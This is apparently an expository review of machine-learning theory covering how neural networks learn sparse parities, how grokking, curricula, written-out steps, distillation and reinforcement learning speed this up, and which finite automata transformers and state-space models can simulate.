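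Sparse initialisation helped on all the same measures, and for large n it worked where the usual random weights failed. Two non-zero weights per neuron worked best, which Edelman and colleagues say they don't fully understand. They also can't explain why more data sometimes made results worse. As the dataset grew, some networks began to succeed, then failed, and succeeded again once the dataset was much larger. The dataset sizes at which these changes happened depended on the amount of weight decay.

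One experiment checked whether a few lucky neurons were responsible. A sparsely initialised network of 100 neurons was trained on a (50, 5)-parity, then the five neurons with the largest final weights were reset to their starting values and trained alone. The error fell quickly, which it didn't do for most randomly initialised groups of five. The experiment used fresh samples, so it supports the idea of lucky neurons but doesn't test it on a small dataset.

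Edelman and colleagues tried the same two changes, more width and sparse initialisation, on 16 real tabular datasets from fields such as finance, health care and physics. As in a sparse parity, many columns in such tables are uninformative, and the answer can change abruptly with the values of a few columns. Neural networks often do worse on this kind of data than random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. More width helped on almost all the datasets, and sparse initialisation helped in some cases, mostly on small samples.

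On the full datasets, the best perceptrons had lower error than the best random forests on seven tasks, higher error on eight and the same error on one. On data about forest cover, the error was 6.3 per cent for the perceptrons and 19.1 per cent for the forests. The changes made perceptrons more sample-efficient, but with only 1 per cent of the data, the forests were still better on 14 of the 16 tasks.

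### Why width helped less on fresh samples

Barak and colleagues had earlier trained networks of up to three million neurons on fresh batches of 128 examples, with three relevant signs among 30, 40 or 50. Beyond a moderate width, the typical number of training steps levelled off, and the main benefit of adding neurons was that very slow runs became rarer.

Both findings can hold because the networks lacked different things. With fresh samples, the noise in the accumulated average keeps shrinking, so even an ordinary neuron eventually detects the signal. Extra neurons save time only if the fastest one detects it much sooner than a typical one. That seems rare with ordinary random weights, since almost none of the million runs by Barak and colleagues finished far ahead of the median.

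Averages estimated from 1,000 fixed examples are off by about 0.03, and more passes over the same examples don't reduce that error. For n = 51 and k = 4, a neuron with equal weights has a Fourier gap of 0.0011, far too small to detect at that precision. A neuron with a larger gap may still succeed, and a wider network is more likely to contain one, so width can determine whether the network learns at all. This explanation is an inference from the theory, which doesn't fully describe how either set of networks trained.

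Counting neurons can also be misleading, because a thousand copies of one neuron are no more useful for this search than a single copy. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* therefore uses an effective width, the number of independent functions whose weighted sums can reproduce every neuron's output to a chosen accuracy. For networks that start with non-negative weights, the paper derives the relation

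effective width × fresh examples ≈ nᵏ⁻¹

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. For a (100, 3)-parity the right-hand side is 10,000, so a tenfold increase in effective width would save nine-tenths of the examples. The theorems cover a single round of gradient measurements. Applying them to a whole training run assumes that each step adds about the same amount of information.

Small experiments roughly agree with that assumption. With three relevant signs among n, for n from 5 to 11, the effective width summed over all steps grew approximately as n². On a (10, 3)-parity, networks with greater effective width fitted their training examples in fewer steps, but past a certain point they took longer to become accurate on test strings. The paper suggests that the output layer fits the training examples using existing features, which leaves little error to drive changes in the first layer.

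This differs from the runs by Edelman and colleagues, where greater width steadily helped. Weight decay may explain some of the difference. Edelman and colleagues used it in all their parity runs, and in the newer experiments the runs with stronger weight decay came closest to the predicted trade-off. Results from a problem with only 1,024 possible strings are also weak evidence about larger problems.

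### Trading time for data: grokking

On sparse parities, grokking happens when the dataset is barely large enough for the network to generalise. With more examples, the delay before good test accuracy disappears, and with too few, the network never generalises. Longer training can therefore replace data over a narrow range of dataset sizes.

For longer training to help, something must keep changing the weights after the network has fitted every example. In the parity experiments by Merrill and colleagues, an example stops contributing to the gradient once the network's output is correct by a fixed margin. Weight decay still shrinks the weights, so examples fall back below the margin and contribute again. A few neurons that respond to the relevant signs can probably restore the margin with smaller weights than a large collection of neurons that fits the examples one by one, so weight decay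 favours them. Barak and colleagues found that more weight decay let a perceptron with 100 neurons generalise from fewer examples, although too much prevented it from fitting the data at all.

Merrill and colleagues described grokking in 2023 as a competition between two parts of the network. They identified the few neurons that computed the parity at the end of training and measured the size of their weights at earlier steps. Until shortly before the jump in test accuracy, these neurons looked like the others. Their weights then grew rapidly while most of the rest shrank towards zero, and soon these neurons alone could reproduce the whole network's predictions. The timing fits a competition, but they didn't intervene on the weights to test whether this growth caused the jump.

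In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) separate the network's final layer, the readout, from the earlier layers, which turn the input into a list of features called the representation. To measure the representation's quality, they project it onto fewer and fewer random directions and record the smallest number at which a linear rule still separates the labels at least half the time. A lower number means a better representation.

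In experiments with perceptrons and transformers on several tasks, including a (40, 3)-parity, between 5 and 50 per cent of the total improvement on test examples came before test accuracy began to rise, depending on the task and network. This contradicts the strict version of an earlier theory, in which the features stay almost fixed until grokking starts, although 5 per cent is a small change. In the same period, the features matched the labels much better on training examples than on test examples, so updates to the readout favoured the training set. This difference was much smaller in control runs without grokking.

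Chou and colleagues conclude that the representation improves slowly throughout training while the readout quickly adapts to the examples. This is compatible with the late growth in weights that Merrill and colleagues saw, because a neuron's weights can shift towards the relevant inputs before they grow.

Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob (2025), in *Egalitarian Gradient Descent*, also attribute the delay to unequal speeds, in this case between directions in the gradient. Their simplest example is a linear model with one input that varies a lot and another that varies very little. If the error falls by 10 per cent per step in the first direction and by 0.1 per cent in the second, halving it takes about 7 steps in the first and 700 in the second. The model can fit its training data using the fast direction alone and still make mistakes on test data until the error in the slow direction has also fallen.

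Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob's method splits each layer's gradient into its principal directions and rescales them to equal strength. On (400, 2), (100, 3) and (50, 4) parities, perceptrons trained this way usually generalised after a few passes through the data, while ordinary gradient descent went through a long plateau. The rescaling adds computation to each step, and in practice they return to ordinary gradient descent once accuracy on held-out data has risen. They prove the speed-up only for the linear example, but the parity results show that the long delay can be avoided even with a small dataset.

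### When more data slows a transformer

Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, compares perceptrons and transformers on parities in which half the bits are relevant, so these parities aren't sparse. With 10,000 training steps, the perceptrons behaved as expected. They reliably learned parities on 16 bits from 8,000 examples and on 22 bits from 80,000. The transformers did best with 8,000 examples and got worse with more. On 18 bits, their accuracy was as follows:

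| Training examples | Accuracy on training examples | Accuracy on test examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% | 53.7% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% | 54.9% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% |

The transformer memorised a training set of 2,400 examples but couldn't fit one of 80,000 in the time available. When Paren increased the number of steps in proportion to the dataset, 80,000 examples were enough for perfect accuracy on 18 bits. More data therefore required many more steps but didn't lower the accuracy that the transformer could eventually reach.

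Paren argues that some of the slowdown remains even with longer training. On 22 bits, training accuracy was 90.4 per cent with 24,000 examples but only 77.1 per cent with 240,000, even though the larger dataset was given ten times as many steps. But the smaller dataset is easier to memorise, and test accuracy was higher with the larger one, at 70.2 against 59.7 per cent. The results for a fixed number of steps are stronger evidence, because both training and test accuracy fell with more data. The cause is still unknown, but Paren suggests that more varied data may make the gradients noisier.

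When Paren flipped some of the labels, the perceptrons often memorised the errors, while the transformers were more likely to learn the underlying parity. The transformers had more trouble with long parities. These differences can't be attributed to architecture alone, because the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and, unlike the perceptrons, used weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

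### Many sudden steps, one smooth curve

Networks usually learn a single parity suddenly, but the average loss of large networks tends to fall smoothly as a power of network size, amount of data or training time. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) reproduces both patterns by training networks on many sparse parities at once, some much more common in the data than others. The network learns each parity abruptly, at a different time, and the loss averaged over all of them follows a power law.

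Suppose the i-th most common parity appears with a frequency proportional to 1/i². If the network has learned the n most common ones, the share of examples it still can't answer is roughly proportional to 1/n. If every parity requires the same number of its own examples, the network learns the n-th after a training time proportional to n². Four times as much training therefore doubles the number of parities learned and halves the remaining loss. By the same reasoning, for frequencies proportional to 1/iᵅ with α above 1, the loss falls as training time to the power −(α − 1)/α.

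*An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) points out that the argument assumes separate skills whose frequencies follow a power law. This dataset was designed to meet both assumptions, but the predicted exponent is still only approximate. When *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) repeated the experiment with different settings of the Adam optimiser, the exponents changed. With the best-performing settings, the loss tended to fall somewhat faster than predicted, with exponents between (α − 1)/α and α − 1.

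## Which changes to the training data make a hard parity easy?

The difficulty described so far assumes that the inputs are strings of fair coin flips and that the only label is the final product. Under these conditions, a nearly correct guess at the positions correlates with the label no better than a completely wrong one. A trainer can change this by adding a signal that correlates with part of the answer, so that the network can find the positions one or a few at a time. How useful this is depends on what the trainer must already know to do it.

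### Easier terms in the target

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compare two targets that depend on the same three signs:

x₁x₂x₃ and x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

The second target is a number (−3, −1, 1 or 3) instead of a sign. The first target is one of its terms, yet a network can learn the second from far fewer examples.

A single neuron shows why. Let u be its weighted sum, and suppose its activation function has slope 1 + u + u²/2 near zero. Early in training, the gradient pushes weight i in proportion to the average of target × xᵢ × slope. The largest terms are:

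| Weight | Push from x₁x₂x₃ | Push from x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ | w₂w₃ | 1 |
| w₂ | w₁w₃ | w₁ |
| w₃ | w₁w₂ | w₁w₂ |

If all three weights start at zero, training on the plain parity doesn't move any of them, because the push on each weight depends on the other two, which are also zero. With the second target, w₁ starts growing immediately and pushes w₂, and then w₁ and w₂ together push w₃. After a short time t, the weights are about t, t²/2 and t⁴/8. Real networks start with small random weights of about 1/√n, so at n = 100 the first pushes from the plain parity are about 0.01, compared with 1 for w₁ in the second target. Detecting a signal a hundred times weaker takes about 10,000 times as many examples.

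A target has the merged-staircase property if its terms can be ordered so that each one introduces at most one new position. For a fixed number of relevant signs, Abbe and colleagues prove that very wide two-layer networks can learn a target from a number of examples proportional to n only if it has this property. The property is also sufficient for almost all choices of coefficients. One exception is x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₄, which stays the same if we swap position 1 with 2 and position 3 with 4. Training keeps the weights equal within each pair, so the network gives x₂x₃ as much weight as x₁x₃, although only x₁x₃ is in the target.

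Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, extend this to targets whose terms can add several new positions at once. The leap complexity L of a target is the largest number of new positions that any term adds, when the terms are ordered to make that number as small as possible. The staircase above has leap 1 and the plain parity x₁x₂x₃ has leap 3. The target x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ has leap 2 because its second term adds two new positions. Once w₁ has grown, w₂ and w₃ still depend on each other to grow.

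They conjecture that training on fresh samples takes about nᴸ⁻¹ steps, or about n steps if L is 1. A parity of eight signs among 100 would then take about 10¹⁴ steps. Adding the product of the first four of those signs to the target would reduce that to about 10⁶. The proof covers a class of targets with Gaussian inputs and a modified training procedure, so the evidence for random signs is mainly experimental. In one run with n = 100, the target was a sum of products of 1, 5, 9 and 14 signs, each including all the signs in the one before. The network learned the four terms in that order, and the loss plateaued between them.

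A trainer would have to know the relevant positions to add such terms on purpose. But a target may have this structure naturally, and the leap then gives an estimate of how long training will take.

### Biased inputs

Cornacchia and Mossel (2023), in *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities*, leave the target alone and change the strings. Suppose each sign is +1 with probability p, so that its average is μ = 2p − 1. The covariance of a sign with the label, which is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, is then

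- μᵏ⁻¹ − μᵏ⁺¹ for a relevant sign
- 0 for an irrelevant sign

With fair coin flips, μ is 0 and both values are zero for any k above 1. With 20 relevant signs and p = 39/40, μ is 0.95 and each relevant sign has a covariance of about 0.037. An estimate from 1,000 examples is typically off by only 0.01, so the relevant signs already stand out. At this bias, the average number of −1s among the 20 relevant signs is 0.5, so a label of −1 usually means that exactly one of them is −1. The bias has to be strong when k is large, because with 20 relevant signs and p = 0.6 the covariance would be only about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴.

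Training only on biased strings isn't enough, though. A string of 100 signs contains on average 2.5 minus signs at p = 39/40 but 50 under fair coin flips, so the training strings are nothing like the ones the network will be given later. Cornacchia and Mossel therefore use a curriculum, a planned order of training data, that starts with biased strings and then switches to fair ones.

With this curriculum, a two-layer perceptron with 100 neurons learned a (100, 20)-parity in 16,000 epochs. Without it, the same network made no progress in 25,000 epochs, which is unsurprising with about 5 × 10²⁰ candidate sets. Error on fair strings stayed at 50 per cent throughout the biased phase and fell quickly after the switch, another case of hidden progress. They also prove that a two-phase curriculum can learn parities of even size in about n³k⁸ operations, ignoring logarithmic factors. In the proof,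 the first layer is trained on biased strings and the second on fair ones, using a special loss function. These results are consistent with the SQ bound for sparse parities, because that bound relies on fair coin flips to make different parities orthogonal.

The curriculum can fail if the relevant positions depend on how many signs in the string are +1. Biased strings may then reveal only one of the hidden sets of positions, and what the network learns from them is useless for finding the other. For any fixed number of phases, Cornacchia and Mossel construct a target of this kind that noisy gradient descent can't learn in polynomial time.

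The trainer doesn't need to know the relevant positions, but does need correct labels for strings from a chosen distribution. This is a strong requirement, because anyone who can get a label for any string could find the positions without a neural network, by flipping one sign at a time and seeing when the label changes. For 100 signs, this takes 101 labels. *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (2023) considers a less demanding case, in which the dataset already contains both kinds of strings and the trainer chooses only their order. When the biased strings were a small enough share of the data, putting them first still reduced the number of examples and training steps needed, although the benefit was weaker for a transformer than for a perceptron.

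### Written-out steps

In a chain of thought, a model writes out intermediate results before its answer. *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses the running products of the relevant signs as the intermediate results. If the relevant positions are 1, 2 and 4, the string + − + − + has the running products +, − and +, and the last one is the label. A parity counter that read only the relevant signs would go through the same sequence of states.

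Multiplying two consecutive results cancels every sign but one, so the network has to find only one position out of n at each step. If 20 of 100 positions are relevant, a program that eliminates wrong positions could almost always find all the relevant ones from 20 worked examples.

Transformers need many more examples than that, but the steps still help a lot. With n = 100, a one-layer transformer trained without steps could not learn the parity within its sample budget once k reached 4. With steps, it learned parities of every size tested from 20 to 100, and the number of examples it needed grew roughly in proportion to k. In a smaller problem with 20 relevant signs among 40, its attention at each step settled mainly on the one position needed for that step.

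Wen and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer can compute such a parity directly, so it doesn't need the steps to represent the answer. It can also learn without the steps if it sees the same data often enough. On a (20, 6)-parity with 10,000 examples, most of the transformers reached perfect accuracy within 1,000 passes through the data, while five passes were enough with steps. A larger transformer learned this parity without steps from 50,000 examples but failed with a million, which fits the slowdown Paren found with larger datasets.

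*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) arranges the steps as a tree. The first steps multiply pairs of relevant signs, and later steps multiply pairs of those products. This splits a parity of k signs into k − 1 problems with two signs each. For n = 64 and k = 32, there are 1.8 × 10¹⁸ candidate sets for the whole parity but fewer than 4,400 candidate pairs for any one step.

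Kim and Suzuki's one-layer transformer has a fixed function that turns the average of two signs into their product. It returns −1 for an average of 0, which means the signs differ, and +1 for an average of +1 or −1. The network only has to learn which two positions to attend to at each step. Only the right pair's product correlates with the correct result of the step. Slightly more than n² examples are enough to detect this correlation in the gradient, and Kim and Suzuki prove that the network can then learn every step in a single large update.

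This proof assumes teacher forcing, which means that during training the network receives the correct earlier results instead of its own. In experiments with n = 64, k = 32 and 100,000 examples, extra computation did not help without supervised steps. In one version, the transformer ran 31 times in a row, enough for the whole chain, but the loss covered only the final answer. The transformer learned nothing, and its output stayed near zero.

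In another version, the loss covered every step, but the network had to build on its own earlier results. Many steps improved, but the final answer stayed at chance because errors in the early products spoiled the later ones. Teacher forcing solved the problem. So did a filter that set later steps to zero until the earlier ones carried usable information, and with this filter the network learned the tree one level at a time.

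All these versions except the one scored only on its answer require someone who knows the relevant positions to write out correct steps. Once a network has learned to produce these steps, a trainer may want it to give the answer without them. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) describes a curriculum for this that starts with the full chain and removes its steps one at a time from the beginning.

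### Half-trained teachers

In distillation, a student network learns from the outputs of a teacher network. A teacher that has fully learned a parity helps little, because its outputs are the same as the labels. *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum* (Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a partly trained teacher can be much better.

They trained a teacher with 50,000 neurons on a (100, 6)-parity and saved copies of it, called checkpoints, during training. Its accuracy rose from chance to nearly perfect after about 10 million steps. A student with 100 neurons then learned from one of these checkpoints for a million steps before switching to the finished teacher. The student reached 100 per cent accuracy with the checkpoint from 10.2 million steps, in the middle of the rise. Checkpoints from 9.7 million and 10.8 million steps, at the beginning and end of the rise,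 didn't work.

Midway through the teacher's rise in accuracy, its outputs correlate with individual relevant signs, which the true labels never do. The teacher still makes many mistakes, but these depend on the relevant signs and so help the student find those signs. The correlations fade as the teacher becomes accurate. For a simplified training schedule, Panigrahi and colleagues prove that a student with an intermediate checkpoint needs about 2ᵏn² examples, while learning from the labels takes at least nᵏ⁻¹. With n = 100 and k = 6, these come to 640,000 and 10 billion examples, ignoring constants, logarithms and the dependence on the final error.

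Nobody has to know the relevant positions, but the teacher must already have found them through slow training. Only the student learns faster, and the bound doesn't count the teacher's training. The trainer also has to pick a useful checkpoint, although the student also learned quickly from a series of evenly spaced checkpoints. *Efficient Knowledge Distillation via Curriculum Extraction* (2025) avoids saved checkpoints by training the student first on the finished teacher's hidden layers and then on its final outputs. On sparse parities, this was far more efficient than using the final outputs alone and about as good as using a well-chosen checkpoint.

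### Rewards for correct answers

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) studies the case where worked examples are available but rare. The task is to compute the parity of all 50 signs in a string, so no position is irrelevant. In one experiment, 25 per cent of the training examples contained the running products and the rest gave only the answer. The transformer first learned to predict the next symbol in these examples.

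The model learned the worked examples quickly but couldn't learn the parity from answers alone. When the researchers sampled from its predictions, it wrote out correct steps about 25 per cent of the time and guessed otherwise, so its overall accuracy was 62.5 per cent. When they always took its most probable next symbol, it gave short answers and did no better than chance, even after about ten million examples.

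Let p be the share of worked examples. The first running product is the first sign, x₁, and a short guess is also x₁ half the time. After writing x₁, the model therefore continues with probability proportional to p and stops with probability proportional to (1 − p)/2. Continuing is more likely than stopping only if p is above one third, and the transformers' accuracy changed at about that value.

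Reinforcement learning adjusts a model according to a reward for its own outputs. In the simplest version, the model generates answers and trains only on the correct ones. Chains of steps are nearly always correct and short guesses are correct half the time, so each round doubles the odds of a chain. One round raises the share of chains from 25 to 40 per cent, which is above the threshold. Starting from 1 per cent, it takes six rounds to pass the threshold. In the experiments, accuracy rose to 100 per cent after very little reinforcement learning, while responses grew from one symbol to 50. Starting reinforcement learning too early sometimes made responses longer without making the answers correct.

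Tsilivis and colleagues prove that the whole procedure takes polynomial time for a simpler model made of linear predictors, as long as worked examples are not exponentially rare. The proof uses a reward that checks every written step, but in the experiments a reward for the final answer alone was usually enough, so the trainer needed only the correct answers at this stage. Someone still had to supply the worked examples earlier, and reinforcement learning made the model use a method it had already learned from them. When the task was multiplying seven-digit numbers and 10 per cent of the examples were worked, the model never learned the steps in the first phase, so it had no method for reinforcement learning to strengthen.

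A more detailed reward can replace worked examples. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025) proves that a simplified transformer can learn all the steps of a k-sign parity in one update if it receives a separate reward for each step. Giving those rewards requires a checker that can compute the correct result of every step, so whoever builds it must know which signs are relevant.

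## How can a network without recurrence simulate a finite automaton?

A transformer that writes out intermediate steps can go through the states of an automaton one at a time. Without those steps, it has to produce every state in a single pass through its layers. This is possible only if some setting of its weights gives the right answers, and training must then find that setting.

A recurrent network can simulate any semiautomaton on a sequence of T symbols by storing the current state in its hidden state and applying the transition rule once per symbol. A transformer with T layers could do the same by computing one transition per layer. But each layer can use only what the layers below it have computed, so a six-layer transformer that worked this way could process only the first six symbols.

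A network without recurrence could also process several symbols per layer. For 100 symbols from a two-letter alphabet, ten layers could process ten symbols each, using a lookup table with 1,024 rows. For 10,000 symbols, a hundred layers would each process a hundred symbols, and the table would need about 10³⁰ rows. Liu and colleagues define a shortcut as any network whose depth grows more slowly than the input length T. Because that definition allows networks with tables this large, they look for shortcuts whose width is at most polynomial in T, the number of states and the size of the alphabet.

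### Composing maps in pairs

Each input symbol determines a map that gives the next state for every possible current state. In the row of four cells, the symbol L moves a marker in cells 1, 2, 3 and 4 to cells 1, 1, 2 and 3, so we can write its map as 1123. The map for R is 2344. Two consecutive moves combine into another such map. For example, L L gives 1112. A network can compute this combined map without knowing where the marker started, so it can process all parts of a sequence at the same time.

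The eight moves L L R R R L L R take three rounds:

| Round | Maps |
|---|---|
| 1 | LL = 1112, RR = 3444, RL = 1233, LR = 2234 |
| 2 | LLRR = 3334, RLLR = 2233 |
| 3 | LLRRRLLR = 3333 |

The map for L L R R comes from applying 1112 and then 3444 to each starting cell. Cells 1, 2 and 3 lead to cell 1 and then to cell 3, while cell 4 leads to cell 2 and then to cell 4. According to the final map, the marker is in cell 3 after eight moves, wherever it started.

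The same method can also give the state after every symbol, which state tracking requires. In the first round, each position composes its own map with the map held one position earlier. In the second round it uses the map from two positions earlier, and in the third from four. Each map covers twice as many symbols after every round until it reaches back to the start of the sequence, so a thousand symbols take ten rounds.

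Liu and colleagues prove that transformers can simulate every semiautomaton with a depth proportional to log T. Their proof uses the fact that attention can put nearly all its weight on a single position, which lets each position fetch exactly the map it needs. With |Q| states, the network needs on the order of |Q| numbers to hold a map and |Q|² neurons to compose two maps, regardless of sequence length. An ordinary perceptron of the same depth could do the same computation, but a transformer needs far fewer parameters because it uses the same weights at every position.

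### Counters, memories and the Krohn-Rhodes theorem

Some automata need even less depth. The parity counter's state doesn't depend on the order of its inputs, so a single transformer layer can simulate it. The layer attends equally to all the symbols so far, which gives the fraction that are ones. After 1 0 1 1 0 1 1, this fraction is 5/7. Since this is the seventh position, the count is five, and the perceptron in the same layer only has to map five to odd.

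A ReLU perceptron needs a number of neurons proportional to T to fit the alternation between even and odd totals, but a few neurons with a sine-wave activation would be enough. The attention average must also be precise enough to distinguish 500 ones in 1,000 symbols from 501, so its precision in bits must grow with log T.

A single layer is also enough to simulate a resettable memory. Its inputs are instructions to store a particular value or to do nothing, and its state is the last value stored. Only the latest "store" instruction matters, so the layer can attend to that position instead of counting instructions.

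The Krohn-Rhodes theorem, published in 1965, shows how to split a finite automaton into simple components, much as a whole number splits into primes. For a large class of automata, called solvable, the only components needed are modular counters, which count up to a fixed number and start again, and resettable memories. The components form a cascade, in which each one reads the original input and the states of the components before it.

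One example is a dial with positions 0, 1 and 2 and an arrow that points clockwise or anticlockwise. The symbol F flips the arrow, and M moves the dial one position in the arrow's direction. The order matters, because F M and M F leave the dial in different positions. But the arrow depends only on the number of Fs, so a parity counter in the first layer can track it. The second layer counts each M as +1 if the arrow is clockwise and −1 if it is anticlockwise, then takes the total modulo 3. These two layers are enough for a sequence of any length. In the sequence F M M F M, with the arrow clockwise at the start, the three Ms count as −1, −1 and +1. The total is −1, which equals 2 modulo 3, so a dial that began at 0 ends at 2.

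Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer can simulate any solvable semiautomaton with a depth that doesn't depend on the input length T. Their general depth bound is proportional to |Q|² log |Q|. For ten states that is about 330 layers, ignoring constants, while composing maps in pairs would take 20 rounds for a million symbols. At practical lengths, the general construction is therefore useful only for automata whose decompositions need far fewer layers than the bound allows, such as the dial. They also point out that the theorem guarantees that a decomposition exists but doesn't show how to find it, so a programmer or a training procedure still has to search for one.

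### Two layers for a row of cells

Attention does much better than the general bound on the row of cells. Liu and colleagues prove that two layers can simulate a row with any number of cells, for sequences of any length, by finding when the marker last touched a wall.

The eight moves L L R R R L L R show why this works. The first layer ignores the walls and adds up the moves, with R as +1 and L as −1. The running totals are −1, −2, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1 and 0. Between the second and fifth moves the total rises by 3, which is enough to bring the marker to the right-hand wall from any of the four cells, so the marker must be in cell 4 after the fifth move. After that, the total never falls more than 2 below its value at the fifth move, so the marker doesn't reach the left-hand wall. The total also never rises above that value, so the marker doesn't push against the right-hand wall again. The final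 total is 1 lower than after the fifth move, which puts the marker in cell 3, the same answer as before.

The second layer has to find the last time the marker was certainly at a wall, which it can do by using attention over the earlier running totals. The number of attention outputs grows in proportion to the number of cells, and the width of the perceptron grows with T. The two-layer version also needs max-pooling, which returns the largest of several numbers. Without it, the perceptron has to be much wider or somewhat deeper. Liu and colleagues leave open which other automata allow a similar saving.

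### Why five objects are harder than four

Constant depth seems insufficient for a problem that is easy to state. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, describe a text that lists swaps of five balls, such as "swap ball 1 and 3". To say where a particular ball ends up, a model has to compose permutations of five objects. They also show that following a chess game can be just as hard if each move is recorded only as the squares a piece leaves and enters, because suitable sequences of moves can permute five pieces in any way.

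Permutations of five objects differ from permutations of four in how much the order of performing them matters. The commutator of two permutations a and b is the result of performing a, then b, then undoing a, then undoing b. It moves nothing exactly when the order of a and b makes no difference. The six permutations of three objects have only three different commutators, counting the one that moves nothing. These three are rotations, and the order of rotations doesn't matter, so their own commutators move nothing.

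Repeating this step with each new set of permutations gives the following numbers:

- for three objects, 6, 3, 1
- for four objects, 24, 12, 4, 1
- for five objects, 120, 60, 60, 60, and so on

A group of permutations is solvable if the sequence reaches 1. Each drop then corresponds to a part of the problem in which order doesn't matter once the earlier parts are known, so counters can track it. The dial and its arrow have six joint states and behave exactly like the permutations of three objects, with the arrow as the first part and the dial as the second. For five objects, the sequence stops at the 60 even permutations, those made of an even number of swaps, which can't be split further into parts that counters can track.

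A semiautomaton is non-solvable if its transitions contain such a group. Liu and colleagues say the smallest example has 60 states, but 60 is the number of permutations in the group. An automaton that tracks one ball among five cups needs only five states, and its transitions still include every permutation of the cups.

### Barrington's theorem

The commutators that never disappear also make it possible to compute with permutations, as David Barrington showed in 1986. Let a and b move the balls in five numbered cups as follows:

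a: 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 5 → 1
b: 1 → 3 → 5 → 4 → 2 → 1

Performing a, then b, then undoing a and then b moves the balls by

1 → 3 → 2 → 5 → 4 → 1

Now suppose we perform and undo a only if one condition is true, and b only if another is true. If either condition is false, the remaining moves cancel and every ball returns to its cup. If both are true, every ball ends up in a different cup. The final arrangement therefore gives the logical AND of the two conditions.

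The result is again a cycle through all five cups, so after relabelling it can take the place of a or b in a larger calculation. Adding a fixed permutation at the end swaps true and false, which gives NOT. AND and NOT can express any logical formula. Each level of nesting makes the list of permutations at most four times as long, so ten levels take at most about a million permutations. In a solvable group, commutators nested beyond a fixed number of levels move nothing, so the method fails beyond that depth.

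Complexity theorists state the consequence in terms of circuits, or networks of logic gates. The class NC¹ contains the problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with a polynomial number of gates and a depth proportional to the logarithm of the input length. Because the depth is logarithmic, the list still has polynomial length after growing fourfold at each level. The ability to track five balls is therefore enough to solve every problem in NC¹ with little extra work. *Topology inside NC¹* (2026) describes the class equivalently as everything that polynomial-size circuits of constant width can compute. Such a circuit may be long, but like a finite automaton it passes only a fixed number of bits from one stage to the next.

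TC⁰ is the class of problems that constant-depth circuits can solve with a polynomial number of threshold gates. A threshold gate takes any number of inputs and outputs 1 when at least a certain number of them are 1. It resembles a neuron, and the blog Computational Complexity (2025) describes TC⁰ as a rough theoretical model for neural networks. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a fixed-depth transformer whose numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the input length can solve only problems in TC⁰.

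Everything in TC⁰ is also in NC¹, but nobody knows whether the reverse holds. If the classes differ, no transformer of fixed depth and polynomial width can track five balls over sequences of every length. Liu and colleagues prove the same conditional result for all non-solvable semiautomata. Composing maps in pairs still works, because the depth it requires grows with log T.

The result concerns arbitrarily long inputs, so it doesn't determine how a particular model will do on inputs of a particular length. A large enough six-layer transformer might track a hundred swaps perfectly. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) cautions that the bound doesn't establish why a model makes mistakes on finite test inputs.

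### An open question

Whether TC⁰ equals NC¹ was apparently still an open question in late 2026. *TC0 wires*, an entry in an online list of open problems, recorded it as open in August, and *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, from November, still treats it as a conjecture that the classes differ. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) explains that ReLU networks can imitate threshold gates, so proving that some function requires deep ReLU networks could also settle open questions about circuits.

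The known lower bounds for threshold circuits are still very weak. According to *TC0 wires*, the best one for parity is that a circuit of depth d needs at least about n^(1 + c⁻ᵈ) wires for n inputs, where c is about 2.41. For a million inputs at depth 5, that is only about 1.2 million wires, ignoring constants. Yet Chen and Tell showed in 2019 that a bound of the same form would separate TC⁰ from NC¹ if it held for an NC¹-complete problem, such as tracking five balls, and for every c above 1.

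Numerical precision can restrict transformers further. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) reports a 2025 result that transformers fall within AC⁰ if they have constant precision and round after every operation. AC⁰ is the class of constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits without threshold gates, which can't compute parity for inputs of arbitrary length. The one-layer parity counter avoids this limit only because its precision grows with sequence length.

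Even with growing precision, it is uncertain exactly which automata transformers can track. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) concludes that they can track only solvable automata if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, and that nobody knows whether they can track all solvable automata. The construction by Liu and colleagues doesn't answer this for a single network of fixed size, since its perceptron layers generally have to widen as sequences get longer.

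### State-space models

Recurrent networks can track five balls, but they are slow to train because each update has to wait for the one before. State-space models, such as S4 and Mamba, keep a recurrent state and make its update linear:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

Here xₜ is the input at step t, and the matrices Aₜ and Bₜ determine how much of the old state and the new input goes into the next state. Written out, the state is a sum of all the inputs so far, each multiplied by its own B and by every later A. A computer can calculate that sum in parallel. Designers hoped this would combine the speed of transformers with the state tracking of recurrent networks.

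Merrill and colleagues prove that the common designs don't achieve this. In S4, the matrix A is the same at every step, so the products are powers of a single matrix. In Mamba, A depends on the input but is diagonal, so each number in the state has its own factor and never mixes with the others. Constant-depth threshold circuits can compute both kinds of product, so a model with a fixed number of such layers stays within TC⁰, like a transformer, and can't track five balls at every length unless TC⁰ and NC¹ are equal. An earlier argument that linear state-space models can imitate any recurrent network assumed an unlimited number of layers.

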